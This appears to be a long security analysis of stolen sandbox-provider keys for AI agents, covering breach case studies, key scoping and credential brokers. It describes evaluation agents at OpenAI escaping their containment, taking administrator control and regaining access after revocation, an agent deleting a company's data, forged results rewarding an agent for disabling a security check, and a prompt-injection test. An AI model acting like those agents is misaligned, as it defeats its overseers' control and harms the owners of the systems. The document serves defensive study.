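One common approach compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. In a simple version, training scores each attempt by subtracting the average from its reward, so a pass gets +0.75 and a failure gets −0.25.

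If an intruder makes all eight attempts pass, the average is 1 and every attempt's difference from it is zero, so the model learns nothing from the task and the developer has wasted the computing. A more careful intruder could change the result of just one failed attempt, choosing one in which the model switches off a security check. Three of the eight then count as passes, the average is 0.375, and that attempt gets +0.625 instead of −0.25, so training encourages the model to switch off the check when it should discourage it.

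One forged result among many thousands would probably have little effect on the model. The intruder would have to reward the same behaviour repeatedly, which a poisoned image could do. Deleting the image later wouldn't undo the training, and the developer might have to go back to an earlier version of the model.

The claims about training and the evaluation example are inferred from how the method works. Singh and colleagues also argue from definitions and hypothetical cases, not from an incident in which someone forged results through a stolen provider account. The steps look feasible for anyone who holds the key, but that doesn't tell us how often intruders would try them or how often developers would notice.

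### The firm's blast radius after 48 hours

In the 48 hours before the invented firm notices the theft, it replaces its 400 sandboxes 96 times:

400 + (96 × 400) = 38,800 sandboxes within reach

20 projects × 2 secrets = 40 downstream credentials

600 spare sandboxes × 48 hours × $0.10 = $2,880

The price of ten cents per sandbox-hour is also invented. At that price, the firm's own 400 sandboxes cost $1,920 over the same period. An intruder who used all the spare capacity would raise the bill to $4,800, two and a half times its normal size, and somebody would probably notice.

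An intruder who wants the credentials only has to open one existing sandbox in each project. That is 20 sandboxes out of 38,800, and the firm is already paying to run them, so the theft adds almost nothing to the sandbox bill. If the intruder then uses the 20 model keys, the charges appear on the firm's account with the model company. Source code theft doesn't appear on any bill, and shutting down all 400 sandboxes for an hour lowers the sandbox bill by $40.

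In this example, an intruder could spend at most $2,880 on extra sandboxes, but that figure reflects very little of the other damage. The 38,800 figure is too high for an intruder searching by hand, since hardly any would look through that many sandboxes. It is more realistic for a poisoned image. An intruder who replaced the image straight after the theft would affect 38,400 sandboxes, all except the 400 already running.

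### What published threat models leave out

Singh and colleagues divide attacks on AI test environments into ten classes. One class, "compromised tenant", describes an attacker who shares hardware with the victim and gets at the victim's data through the host, graphics processor, storage or network. It does not refer to a stolen customer account, as the name might suggest. Their defences include stronger isolation and dedicated hardware, neither of which stops someone who has the victim's key.

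A stolen key fits better in the class for outside attackers, who may use exposed credentials and a cloud API to steal data, block an evaluation or invalidate its evidence. Poisoned container images are in another class, for compromised suppliers. A key holder can do all of this with one credential, so a customer who assigns each class to a different team may underestimate the threat from a stolen key. None of the ten classes lists running up charges.

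*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper about a sandbox for Apple computers, treats the agent as the attacker and defends the sandbox's boundaries with the host machine and the network. That makes sense for a sandbox on someone's own laptop. If the sandbox is rented, an attacker with a stolen key can also get in through the provider's control plane.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses the term "ambient authority leakage" for the exposure created when an agent inherits permissions from its environment, such as a cloud credential that happens to be in a container. The paper's threat model assumes that attackers can influence the agent through what it reads but can't directly change its code or the infrastructure. That assumption fails when an attacker has a provider key, because they can change both the sandbox and the image. The paper also assumes that the infrastructure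 works as designed, which is still true here because the provider is correctly carrying out requests from a valid key.

Goel considers a stolen user account at a company where an agent has wider access than the staff who use it. An attacker with one employee's account can ask the agent for material that the employee couldn't open directly. The same can happen at a sandbox customer if the controller holds the provider key and accepts instructions from ordinary staff accounts.

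In a small experiment with an agent based on GPT-5.1, Goel tested four risks, with ten runs before and ten after adding a defence to each. Secrets in environment variables leaked in all ten runs before Goel cleaned the environment and in none afterwards, and the agent still finished its task every time. Filtering the content the agent read reduced unsafe runs in the prompt injection test only from nine to five. Limiting the agent's tools and checking its scripts reduced unsafe runs to zero in the other two tests.

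The numbers are too small to predict how often this happens in real deployments. Of the four defences, only the cleaned environment would clearly help against someone with the provider key, because it would leave fewer secrets to find. The other three control what the agent reads or does, but an intruder who sends commands through the provider's API doesn't go through the agent.

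## How does this differ from ordinary account compromise?

An intruder can do most of the same things with a stolen provider key as with a stolen cloud key. But a sandbox account might be a different problem, for five reasons. It runs unknown code all day, and nobody is there to answer a second login check. The customer sends it secrets and also relies on its results. Its sandboxes soon disappear, and the intruder may be the agent the customer was trying to contain. Four older kinds of compromise help to test these claims.

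### A stolen login and a leaked cloud key

Someone who steals a personal login gets one person's messages and files. The service has some chance of spotting the intruder, because people have regular habits, such as logging in from the same city every morning, and most have a phone that can receive a code.

A leaked key to a general cloud service such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) is much closer to a leaked sandbox provider key. Software uses both kinds of key, and anyone with a copy can start machines, read stored files and run up a bill. The main difference is that a company's cloud servers mostly run its own programs, often the same version for days, while its sandboxes run whatever code an agent has just written.

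### CircleCI, January 2023

A build service compiles and tests a customer's code after each change, and often installs the finished program on the customer's servers, so it needs the customer's secrets. On 4 January 2023, CircleCI, one such service, announced that it was investigating a security incident and advised customers to replace their stored secrets. It confirmed in its full report on 13 January that an intruder had taken customers' secrets.

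CircleCI traced the theft to malware that copied a login session from an engineer's laptop. The session had already passed two-factor authentication. The engineer could create access tokens for production systems, so the intruder got into some of those systems and on 22 December copied customers' environment variables, tokens and keys. CircleCI had encrypted the data, but the intruder also took encryption keys from a running program. A week later, a customer reported suspicious activity involving its GitHub access, which led CircleCI to discover the theft.

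Customers had to replace every secret they had stored with CircleCI. *CircleCI security alert* (Zuber, 2023) lists access tokens for code hosts, CircleCI's own API tokens, SSH keys and environment variables, which could contain credentials for almost any service. CircleCI revoked its own tokens and replaced customers' GitHub tokens, but it couldn't replace a customer's AWS key or database password. Customers had to replace those at the service that issued them, because deleting CircleCI's copy didn't disable the credential.

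This took some of them a long time. According to the UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023), the ministry declared an incident the morning after the announcement and finished its repairs on 1 February, almost four weeks later. In March CircleCI was still improving its tool for finding stored secrets, because secrets from renamed or deleted projects might not appear on its website.

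When CircleCI published its report, fewer than five customers had told it about break-ins at other services. The true number may be higher, since CircleCI couldn't see whether anyone had used the stolen secrets elsewhere.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The connection used OAuth tokens, which let one service act inside another without a password. Salesloft, the company behind Drift, held those tokens.

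According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's AWS environment and took tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) reports that Salesloft kept deployment secrets in GitHub, so whoever controlled GitHub could reach AWS. From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

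Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder mainly wanted more credentials and searched the exported records for AWS keys, passwords and similar secrets. Cloudflare (2025) checked the support tickets taken from its own Salesforce account and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, presumably pasted in by customers asking for help.

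Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, so customers had to log in again to reconnect. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke the keys in each service. Salesloft at first said the incident didn't affect customers without a Salesforce connection. By 28 August, Larsen and colleagues were advising every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised, because the intruder had also used Drift's email tokens. Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account and issued new secrets for all of them.

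At CircleCI and Drift, the intruder broke into the service itself and took many customers' secrets at once. That is closer to a breach of the sandbox provider than to the theft of one customer's provider key. Salesforce was in the position of a sandbox provider whose customer has lost a key. Its own systems were intact, but it accepted stolen tokens that were still valid.

| | Personal login | Cloud key | Build service | Integration such as Drift | Sandbox account |
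|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual user | One person | Software | Developers and automated builds | Software | The orchestrator |
| Code it runs | None | Mostly the customer's own | The customer's code and outside packages | None from the customer | Code an agent has just written |
| What the customer relies on | Messages and files | Running services and stored data | Test results and finished programs | Chats and sales records | Test results, patches and files |
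| How long the workspace lasts | Years | Often months | One build | Years | Usually minutes or hours |

### Unknown code

A service that runs strangers' code can't easily tell an attack from a normal job. The application on Modal accepted code from anyone, so the first hostile submission from OpenAI's agents would have looked much like any other. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) notes that installing a package, looking up a credential and making an outside request each look ordinary, and only the sequence reveals a breach.

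Build services have a milder version of this problem. Every build runs third-party packages that nobody at the customer has read, but most of the remaining code is written by the customer's own developers and changes little between builds.

The argument is much weaker for requests to the provider's API, because an orchestrator makes the same few requests all day. It rarely has a reason to move an image tag or copy a sandbox in the middle of a job, so an intruder who does either could be easier to spot than one in a busy employee's account. A patient intruder could try to imitate the orchestrator. Cloudflare's intruder looked up Salesforce's request limits before the main theft, and Cloudflare believes this was to avoid detection.

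### Nobody to answer a second check

Passkeys, which replace passwords with a key on the owner's device, require a human gesture at every use. Ganesan (2026) explains in *Agent Authenticator* that an autonomous program therefore can't use one. The invented firm starts 800 sandboxes an hour, more than any employee could approve.

But cloud keys and Drift's tokens also work without a person logging in. And requiring a person to log in didn't protect CircleCI, because the intruder copied an engineer's session after the engineer had passed two-factor authentication.

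Software can also run an account without shutting people out completely. Ganesan proposes keeping an agent's keys in secure hardware and sending only high-risk actions to a person's phone for approval. Ganesan hasn't built the full system, so its practical drawbacks are unknown. In a sandbox account, the actions that most need approval, such as creating a new key or changing the image, are probably rare enough for a person to handle. Goel warns about approval fatigue, which is a good reason to require approval for only a few actions.

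### Secrets out, results back

Build services are the closest match here, because customers send them code and secrets and then install what comes back. After the CircleCI breach, customers most often asked whether they could still build. CircleCI had replaced all its production machines by then, which it said also removed the risk that a corrupted one was still in use.

An agent's output is harder to check than a build's. If a build is repeatable, a customer who suspects tampering can build the same code somewhere else and compare the two programs. An agent given the same task twice will often write different code, so a mismatch doesn't prove much.

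Another agent may also read the results before any person does. For example, agents can use Anthropic's memory stores across sessions. The program that runs the agent's tools keeps a copy of the store in the sandbox and sends changes back to Anthropic, so an intruder in one sandbox could presumably leave false information for later sessions. Attaching the store as read-only stops changes from being sent back, but commands in the sandbox can still alter the copy that the current session reads.

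### Evidence that disappears

By the time the hypothetical firm notices the theft, it has deleted tens of thousands of sandboxes and their contents. Investigators often lose evidence this way with build services, but rarely with stolen mailboxes.

Still, evidence can survive even when an intruder deletes what they used. On 17 August, Cloudflare's intruder exported the support tickets in just over three minutes and then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. A sandbox customer could do something similar if it or the provider had kept a log of requests somewhere outside the sandbox. That log would show when someone opened a sandbox, but not necessarily what a program did inside it.

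How much survives therefore depends partly on the customer. Anthropic leaves it to customers to decide how long to keep the conversation content and tool output that reach their side, and a customer whose only copy is in the sandbox loses that data when the sandbox is gone.

### The agent as the intruder

In the older cases, the intruder is someone outside the system who wants to get in, but an agent may already be inside. Ganesan lists a 2026 incident in which an attacker hijacked several coding agents in build systems through the title of a proposed code change, and the agents leaked the repository's secrets. An outsider was still directing those agents. In the July incident, nobody was directing OpenAI's agents, which were trying to complete their evaluation tasks.

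Those agents also attacked the systems that OpenAI used to contain them. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a cluster of machines connected to OpenAI's research environment, and obtained tokens for the services that stored its secrets and managed its cloud permissions. This shows that an agent can take over much of the system meant to contain it, although OpenAI ran the environment itself, so the agents didn't steal a key to a rented account.

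Revoking a stolen credential usually shuts the attacker out, but it worked badly against these agents because OpenAI's own systems kept starting new ones that behaved in the same way. On 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised package server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way onto the internet. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found signing material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package service.

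By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all workloads using the main model's family except those using one version, which it found and shut down six days later. CircleCI and Salesloft could not stop their intruders this way because they were not running them. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment, the effort to make models pursue what their developers intend, as of security.

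Goel compares an agent that misuses inherited credentials to an insider. The comparison is useful up to a point, but a company that shuts down the agent may replace it with an exact copy, which can't happen when it dismisses a dishonest employee.

### Is it really a new problem?

A sceptic could reasonably call this machine-credential compromise, which cloud and build engineers have dealt with for years. Goel finds that many of the risks come from giving agents too much access rather than from new kinds of vulnerability. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, describes the July attack as a classic pattern: the agents explored the network, gained more privileges, took the data and cleaned up after themselves.

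Weak credentials are also a problem in ordinary account compromise. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, programs that connect agents to other tools. Of these, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

Much of the old advice still applies. In January 2023, CircleCI told customers to use short-lived tokens instead of stored keys where possible, accept connections only from known addresses, and limit each secret to the projects that need it. After the July attack, the Cloud Security Alliance recommended short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials and strict limits on outbound connections. A firm that followed either list would be much safer than the hypothetical firm with its single permanent key.

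When the thief is human, a compromised sandbox provider account is mostly like any other compromised account. A customer who has prepared properly for a leaked cloud key is already mostly prepared for this. Buying a special AI security product while leaving a permanent key in a source file gets the priorities wrong.

A difference is one of kind, rather than degree, if the old remedies would leave the problem in place even when done well. Unknown code and vanishing evidence are differences of degree, because build services have both problems on a smaller scale. Two-way trust is also a difference of degree, although results that nobody can reproduce make it more dangerous here. A sandbox account has no person behind it, which distinguishes it from a personal login but not from other machine accounts.

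An intrusion by an agent differs in kind from ordinary account compromise only when the agent goes beyond its instructions without an outsider's help. A hijacked agent is much like a malicious package in a build, and the customer can remove whatever hijacked it. If the behaviour comes from the model itself, revoking the key stops one intrusion, but the customer's next job may start another.

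## How far can a provider key be restricted?

The invented firm's provider key covers all 20 projects, allows every operation and never expires, which makes it about as dangerous as a key can be. It goes against the advice CircleCI gave in 2023 and the advice the Cloud Security Alliance gave after the July attack. But a customer can follow that advice only as far as its sandbox provider allows, and providers differ. Daytona has 21 separate permissions, while an E2B key can do everything in its project.

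### Six limits

A provider can limit which operations a key allows. For example, *Scopes for API Tokens*, from the general cloud company DigitalOcean, lists separate permissions to read, create, update and delete marketplace add-ons. It also lists two broad permissions, one for all reading and one for everything. Both expand as DigitalOcean adds features, so a full-access token made today will later allow operations that its owner didn't consider when creating it.

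A second limit confines the key to one project or account. The key may still allow every operation there, but it does not work on the customer's other projects.

An expiry date limits how long an attacker can use a stolen key. The customer then needs a safe way to issue the next key, which is harder than setting an expiry date.

A provider can also accept a key only from certain internet addresses. Cloudflare's *Restrict tokens* describes this option, which is off by default. The restriction stops a thief who has copied the key to another computer, but not one working from the orchestrator's own host. It is also weaker if the orchestrator runs in a rented sandbox, as in E2B's webhook setup, because other customers' sandboxes may share the orchestrator's outgoing address.

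Binding the token to the client is a stronger restriction. The client generates a cryptographic key pair and keeps the private key. The issuer ties the token to the public key, and the client must sign a proof with the private key for each request. DPoP, an internet standard from 2023, works this way. Someone who finds such a token in a log can't use it, because the log doesn't contain the private key. Malware on the orchestrator's host may be able to copy both the token and the key. Secure hardware can prevent the key from being copied, but the malware could still use the hardware to sign requests for as long as it stays on the host.

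Finally, a quota or budget limits how many sandboxes a key can start or how much it can spend. This helps limit the bill but doesn't stop an intruder from reading source code.

### Why creating, reading and deleting need different keys

The parts of an orchestrator need different permissions, although it is easiest to write one that uses a single key for everything. One part starts sandboxes, another collects results and a third removes what is left. If each part has its own key, limited to its task, someone who steals the first key can run up the bill but can't open sandboxes that are already running. The second key would expose code and results but wouldn't let the thief destroy anything. The third would let the thief stop the firm's work, which is serious but easy to notice. Separating the keys doesn't help if all three are in the same configuration file.

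An agent deleted data belonging to PocketOS, a software company, using a token for Railway, a cloud host. The token allowed deletion. Without that permission, Railway would have returned an error.

A scope also has to be enforced. At OpenAI, the system didn't enforce the scope of a shared credential for Artifactory, a server for software packages.

Even when a provider enforces its scopes, they can overlap in ways that their names don't suggest. Daytona's *Authentication* documents one such overlap. Daytona has one permission for creating and modifying sandboxes and another for deleting them, but it treats setting a deletion schedule as a modification. Someone whose key can only create and modify sandboxes can therefore schedule an existing one for deletion, which permanently erases its local files.

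The same permission lets a key holder attach any of the organisation's stored secrets to a sandbox. If the customer hasn't listed the hosts that may receive a secret, the key holder can obtain its value. Daytona tells customers to set this list for every secret.

The biggest gap is that any valid Daytona key, even one created with no permissions, can run programs in the organisation's running sandboxes, read and change their files, and open a terminal. An engineer might reasonably create a key with no permissions for a status page, expecting it to do little more than list sandboxes. Anyone who stole it could read the source code in all the running ones.

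A Daytona customer can't create a key that can start sandboxes but not look inside them. Daytona calls the organisation the trust boundary for sandbox computing, so in practice customers who need firm separation should use separate organisations.

### What five providers offer

Modal gives software its own accounts, called service users. According to Modal's *Service Users*, a new service user has no access until someone gives it a role in an environment, which is a division of the customer's workspace. A viewer can only read. Modal's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* describes the contributor role as full read and write access, so an orchestrator that needs to start sandboxes can probably also delete them.

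Vercel's *Sandbox Authentication* recommends a short-lived OIDC token, which Vercel supplies automatically to code running on its own platform. An orchestrator running elsewhere uses an access token for the customer's team.

E2B offers a simpler choice, because its *Projects* describes only one boundary, the project. According to *Create an E2B API key*, a guide from StackOne, a company that connects software services, E2B asks only for a name when a customer creates a key, and the keys don't expire.

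| Provider | Limits on operations | Limits on resources | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | Viewer or contributor | Chosen environments | Optional expiry |
| E2B | None | One project | No expiry |
| Daytona | 21 permissions, but every key can enter running sandboxes | One organisation | Optional expiry date |
| Vercel | None described for sandboxes | One project for an OIDC token, a team for an access token | 12 hours for a development OIDC token, automatic renewal on Vercel |
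| Cloudflare | Permission groups | Chosen accounts or internet domains | No expiry unless the customer sets one |

Cloudflare's row describes its API tokens in general, so a customer should check which permission group covers Cloudflare's sandboxes. Each Vercel OIDC token belongs to one project, but its access may not be limited to that project. Vercel tells users who want to work in another project to name it in the command, and doesn't say whether the same token would work there.

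Modal gives service users no access by default, but ordinary members start as contributors in every environment that the customer hasn't restricted. A stolen staff login may therefore give an attacker much more access than the orchestrator's own token would.

Restricting a Modal environment also stops code in other environments from accessing it, but code inside it can still access unrestricted environments. A firm that gives each project its own environment should therefore restrict all of them. According to an earlier version of Modal's guide, these roles were available only on the Team and Enterprise plans.

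Of these guides, only Cloudflare's describes restricting a token by IP address, and none describes binding a token to a particular client. Modal, Daytona and Vercel have customers put the credential in an environment variable, so anyone who can read the variable can copy the credential.

Budget controls are also undeveloped. E2B limits simultaneous sandboxes without distinguishing between a project's keys, and Modal was still planning spending and time limits for individual agents when it announced its environment roles.

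### Separate projects instead of scopes

A customer whose provider doesn't offer scoped keys can split its work across separate accounts, or across projects that have their own keys. At E2B, the hypothetical firm could create 20 projects, each with its own key, so that a thief with one key could reach only 20 sandboxes at a time.

This takes some work, because the firm would have to build its image once in each project or publish it for other projects to use. If one orchestrator holds all 20 keys, anyone who breaks into it gets all of them, so the firm would need to run separate orchestrators or at least keep the keys apart.

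Separate projects also don't distinguish between operations. The thief can still create, read and delete everything in the project whose key they have.

### Keys that do only one job

OpenAI's and Anthropic's environment keys are much narrower than any sandbox provider's keys. At OpenAI, the customer's application has a separate key that can read and write agent sessions and request model output. The key gets access to stored secrets only if the application manages them. OpenAI also recommends a dedicated project for each application or workload.

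Anthropic's environment key doesn't give access to agents' memory stores, which accept only the secret for a particular session. This limits what a stolen environment key exposes, but the session secret can arrive with the job, so a thief who uses the key to take a job from the queue would presumably get that session's secret too.

Both environment keys show that a service can give the most exposed machine a credential with very little power. A sandbox provider could in principle offer a similar credential for starting or stopping a single sandbox.

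### Putting a coordinator in front of the provider

Customers can add limits that their provider lacks by keeping the provider key on their own server and routing everyone else's requests through it. In Crabbox, a tool for leasing remote machines, a server called the coordinator holds the provider credentials, controls what each user may do and enforces cost limits, according to Crabbox's *Operational Security*.

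A Crabbox user can lease machines, keep or release their own leases, and read the records of their own work. An operator is a shared identity for automated programs and has no administrator rights. An administrator can see everyone's leases, delete machines and manage images. Someone who steals a user's token therefore gets that user's leases, but does not get the provider key and cannot replace the image that everyone's machines start from.

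Crabbox also has a service token that can manage workspaces but can't attach to their terminals. Daytona's permissions don't allow this division. A program that only starts and stops machines rarely needs more access than the Crabbox token gives.

User tokens last 180 days by default, but the coordinator keeps checking that the user still belongs to the permitted GitHub organisation. It caches a successful check for five minutes. A former employee's token would soon stop working, but a thief using a current employee's token would pass the check.

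This protection depends on the coordinator, because anyone who breaks into it can use the provider credentials it holds. The customer has moved the most valuable target to a machine that should be easier to defend. Crabbox also has a direct mode, in which a user's computer contacts the provider without the coordinator and needs its own provider credentials. Crabbox says it is designed for a team whose members trust one another, and warns against putting hostile tenants on the same coordinator.

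### The firm's blast radius with narrower keys

Suppose the firm gives each of its 20 projects a separate key and someone steals one of them. The project runs 20 sandboxes at a time and replaces them every 30 minutes, so over 48 hours the thief can reach:

20 + (96 × 20) = 1,940 sandboxes

If the key also expires after an hour and the thief can't renew it, the number falls to:

20 + (2 × 20) = 60 sandboxes

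| Stolen key | Sandboxes within reach | Downstream credentials | Most the thief can spend on extra sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole account, 48 hours | 38,800 | 40 | $2,880 |
| One project, 48 hours | 1,940 | 2 | $2,880 |
| One project, one hour | 60 | 2 | $60 |

The shorter lifetime reduces the number of sandboxes by 97% but doesn't protect either of the project's two secrets. A thief can easily open one sandbox and copy both within an hour, and they keep working after the provider key expires. Expiry is much more effective when the thief finds the key late. A thief who finds it in a log two hours after the firm issued it can't use it.

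Limiting the key to one project doesn't by itself reduce how much a thief could spend, because every project can use the account's 600 spare sandboxes. If the firm could limit each project to 50 sandboxes, the thief would have only 30 spare ones to use and could add at most $3 to the bill in one hour, or $144 over 48 hours.

These figures assume that the provider enforces the limits and that the thief steals the hourly key as soon as the firm issues it. They also assume that nothing the thief does in that hour affects later sandboxes. If the key can change the project's image, the thief could replace the image, and the remaining 1,880 sandboxes in the 48-hour period would start from the thief's version even after the key expired. The key that runs daily jobs shouldn't be able to change images.

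### Who can get the next key?

The most important assumption is that the thief can't obtain the next key. With hourly keys for 20 projects, the firm needs 960 keys in 48 hours, so a program has to issue them. That program needs its own credential, and if a thief gets it, the hourly limit gives little protection because the thief can obtain new keys.

fnox's *Cloudflare* shows how this can happen. fnox is a tool that supplies secrets to other programs. It can use a parent Cloudflare token to create a child token that expires within 24 hours. By default, the child has all the parent's permissions, and the parent needs permission to edit API tokens. Someone who steals only the child has a day at most. Someone who can read the parent can keep creating children until the customer notices.

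Cloudflare warns that a user token with permission to create other tokens can create one with access to any of that user's resources. It recommends giving such a token no other permissions and limiting how long it lasts and which IP addresses can use it.

Daytona's version has stricter limits. On request, Daytona lets customers create a manager key that can issue child keys, but only with permissions it already has. The manager key can list and delete only the keys it created, and a child key can't issue more keys unless the customer specifically allows it. These limits reduce the damage from a stolen child key. The manager key is still a valuable target because it needs every permission that its children will use.

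The usual answer is to keep the issuing credential on a different machine from the orchestrator. Vercel's platform does something similar by supplying fresh tokens to code running on it, so the customer doesn't have to store a permanent credential beside that code. This works against a thief who has copied one token and left, but not against an intruder still inside the orchestrator, who can collect each new token as it arrives. In the firm's case, an intruder who stayed for 48 hours and collected one project's key every hour would again reach 1,940 sandboxes, and one who controlled the issuer could reach all 38,800.

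### Elastic least privilege

All these limits require someone to decide in advance what a job will need. That is difficult with an agent, which may start by reading a list of bugs and discover an hour later that it has to change code. If the customer grants all the access the job might need at the start, the agent usually has far too much. If a person has to approve each addition, they may stop reading the requests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

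An October 2026 proposal builds on least privilege, the security principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can request more, up to a maximum its owner sets. A separate service, the issuer, grants each addition as a lease that expires. In the proposal's example, permission to read a repository lasts at most 60 minutes and permission to write to it lasts at most 20.

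A session that has handled both untrusted text and private data can never get permission to send information out or change a public repository. This rule still applies after the agent gives up access to the private data, because the agent may remember what it read.

Additional permissions also use up a budget that refills over time. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The cost of holding them is:

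cost per minute = *s* × the sum of (weight × repetition factor)

The multiplier *s* rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination of three properties. It is 1.5 when the session has one of them and 3 when it has two. The issuer refuses the third. The repetition factor starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made many recent requests, including refused ones. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline.

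This puts a limit on how much extra authority an agent can hold over any period:

weight of extra permissions × minutes held ≤ starting budget + refills + additions approved by the owner

The example has a budget of 600 units, which refills at 5 units a minute. If the owner adds nothing, the limit over 48 hours would be 600 + (5 × 2,880) = 15,000 units, enough to read about five repositories at once for the whole two days. The real amount would be lower because the multiplier and the repetition factor increase the number of units each permission uses.

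Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier budget-based system for human users had essentially the same limit, and that their changing prices add no further guarantee. The prices are meant to influence the agent's plans. An agent that can see that reading is priced lower than writing might read first, and might save budget by giving up access it no longer needs. Nobody has yet shown that agents would do this reliably.

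The results so far come from a short simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the idea. In one task, an agent fixing a failing build starts with read access, requests write access later and gives up both when it finishes. It has write access for six minutes, and the task costs 93 units. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240.

In another task, a prompt injection tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories, but the budget can't support a ninth. The owner then receives one request for 22 more, which looks strange for an agent meant to summarise bug reports. Nobody approves the request, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight repositories. The issuer refuses both of the agent's attempts to open a public pull request, a proposed code change that could have carried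 the private code.

The agent had access to each of the eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to read a great deal of code. Only the forbidden combination, not the budget, kept it from publishing what it found. Parkinson and colleagues also distinguish limiting exposure from limiting harm. They recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each use.

The proposal treats the agent as possibly hostile, but it assumes the issuer is honest and that every route to the customer's resources goes through the issuer. It does not cover a compromised identity provider, abuse by the people who set the limits, or any credential the customer forgot to include. Real systems also take time to withdraw access, so an agent may briefly exceed the limit.

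For a sandbox customer, the issuer would have to sit between the agents and the provider, much as Crabbox's coordinator does. The issuer would keep the provider key, and the leases and budgets would apply only to requests sent through the issuer. A thief who found an old copy of the provider key in a log could bypass these limits by sending requests straight to the provider.

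## How can secrets for other services be kept out of the sandbox?

A narrower provider key doesn't protect the model key and repository token that the invented firm copies into each sandbox. Keeping them in a credential broker instead removes the easiest thing to steal, but an intruder can still misuse the secrets through the broker. In autumn 2026, two products built on this idea turned out to have serious flaws.

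### One request through a credential broker

Suppose an agent has fixed a bug and needs to open a pull request on GitHub. Its program sends an ordinary HTTPS request with no token or with a placeholder token.

The request first has to reach the broker. Anthropic describes setting environment variables that direct programs to a proxy, but some programs ignore them, including the standard fetch function in Node.js unless the customer changes a setting. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Tuttle (2026) explains that Vercel avoids this problem with a firewall that redirects every outbound TCP connection and DNS lookup. The firewall runs on the host machine, so code inside the virtual machine can't switch it off, even as root.

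The broker then checks the destination. HTTPS encrypts nearly everything except the hostname, so the broker can allow or block a request without decrypting it, but must decrypt it to add a token. Vercel therefore creates a certificate authority for each sandbox, and the sandbox accepts certificates signed by that authority as proof of a website's identity. The firewall uses the authority to present itself as GitHub and read the request. Cloudflare (2026) also creates a separate authority for each sandbox and keeps its private key in a helper process outside the sandbox.

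Once the request is decrypted, the broker can check its method, path and other details against the customer's rules. If the request matches, the broker adds the real token and opens a new encrypted connection to GitHub. On Cloudflare, the customer's code forwards the request over whatever protocol the sandbox used, so a token added to a plain HTTP request would cross the internet unencrypted. Cloudflare therefore tells customers to add credentials only to HTTPS requests.

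The reply also comes back through the broker. GitHub's reply is unlikely to contain the token, but some services return a new token after a login, and some debugging pages repeat every header they receive. A well-designed broker removes these values before the reply enters the sandbox. Searching only for the secret the broker just added would miss a newly issued token, so blocking the addresses that return tokens is probably more reliable.

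A customer can also keep secrets out of the sandbox without decrypting traffic. In one of Anthropic's designs, the agent calls a tool that passes its Git commands to a service outside the sandbox, and that service contacts the repository with the token. Cloudflare's lighter sandboxes can similarly be given a function that uses the credential outside the sandbox and returns only the result. The agent can then do only what the tool allows. But somebody has to write a tool for each service, whereas a decrypting proxy works with any service that uses HTTP.

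OpenAI leaves the customer to set up the broker, an external proxy that adds narrowly scoped credentials for approved destinations. The restricted environment key stays inside the sandbox.

### Variables, files and short-lived tokens

Environment variables are popular because most programs already know how to read them. A hostile package can read them just as easily.

Files have the same problem, and a customer can expose them without noticing by sharing a whole folder with the sandbox. Anthropic lists common files to leave out, such as `.env`, saved Git passwords, cloud credentials and package registry tokens. Making the folder read-only doesn't protect these secrets, since a thief only needs to read them.

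Files can also outlast the sandbox in places the customer can't see. In September, The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw in Cloudflare Containers, the service underneath Cloudflare's sandboxes. A paying customer could read data that other customers' containers had left on the same server's disk, but couldn't choose whose data it was. That data could have included a token from a sandbox file. Cloudflare fixed the flaw.

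Keeping a secret only in memory isn't safe either if code in the sandbox can become root. Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) describes a case where the secret was the customer's own API credential. When a customer authenticated to a sandbox with Daytona's command-line tool or library, the software passed the credential into a process in the sandbox. Daytona's default image let users become root without a password, so anyone with a shell there could read the credential and impersonate the account that had launched the sandbox. Daytona patched every region on 9 April, the day a researcher reported the problem.

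A short-lived token limits how long a stolen copy is useful, but automated thieves can use it before it expires. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 container images containing decoy keys. In the first round of 100 images, the median time before someone used the AWS key was 51 seconds. A token that lasts an hour would still have had more than 59 minutes left. These images were public, and bots watch the registries for new ones, so a token in a private sandbox might take much longer to reach a thief, but an hour is more than enough time to use it once it does.

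The same experiment offers some support for narrow permissions. In the first round, bots emptied the balances behind the OpenAI and Anthropic keys. In the second, some of the keys had locked-down permissions, and nobody used those keys for requests that would have used tokens. The firm can't restrict its model keys that far, because its agents need them to make such requests.

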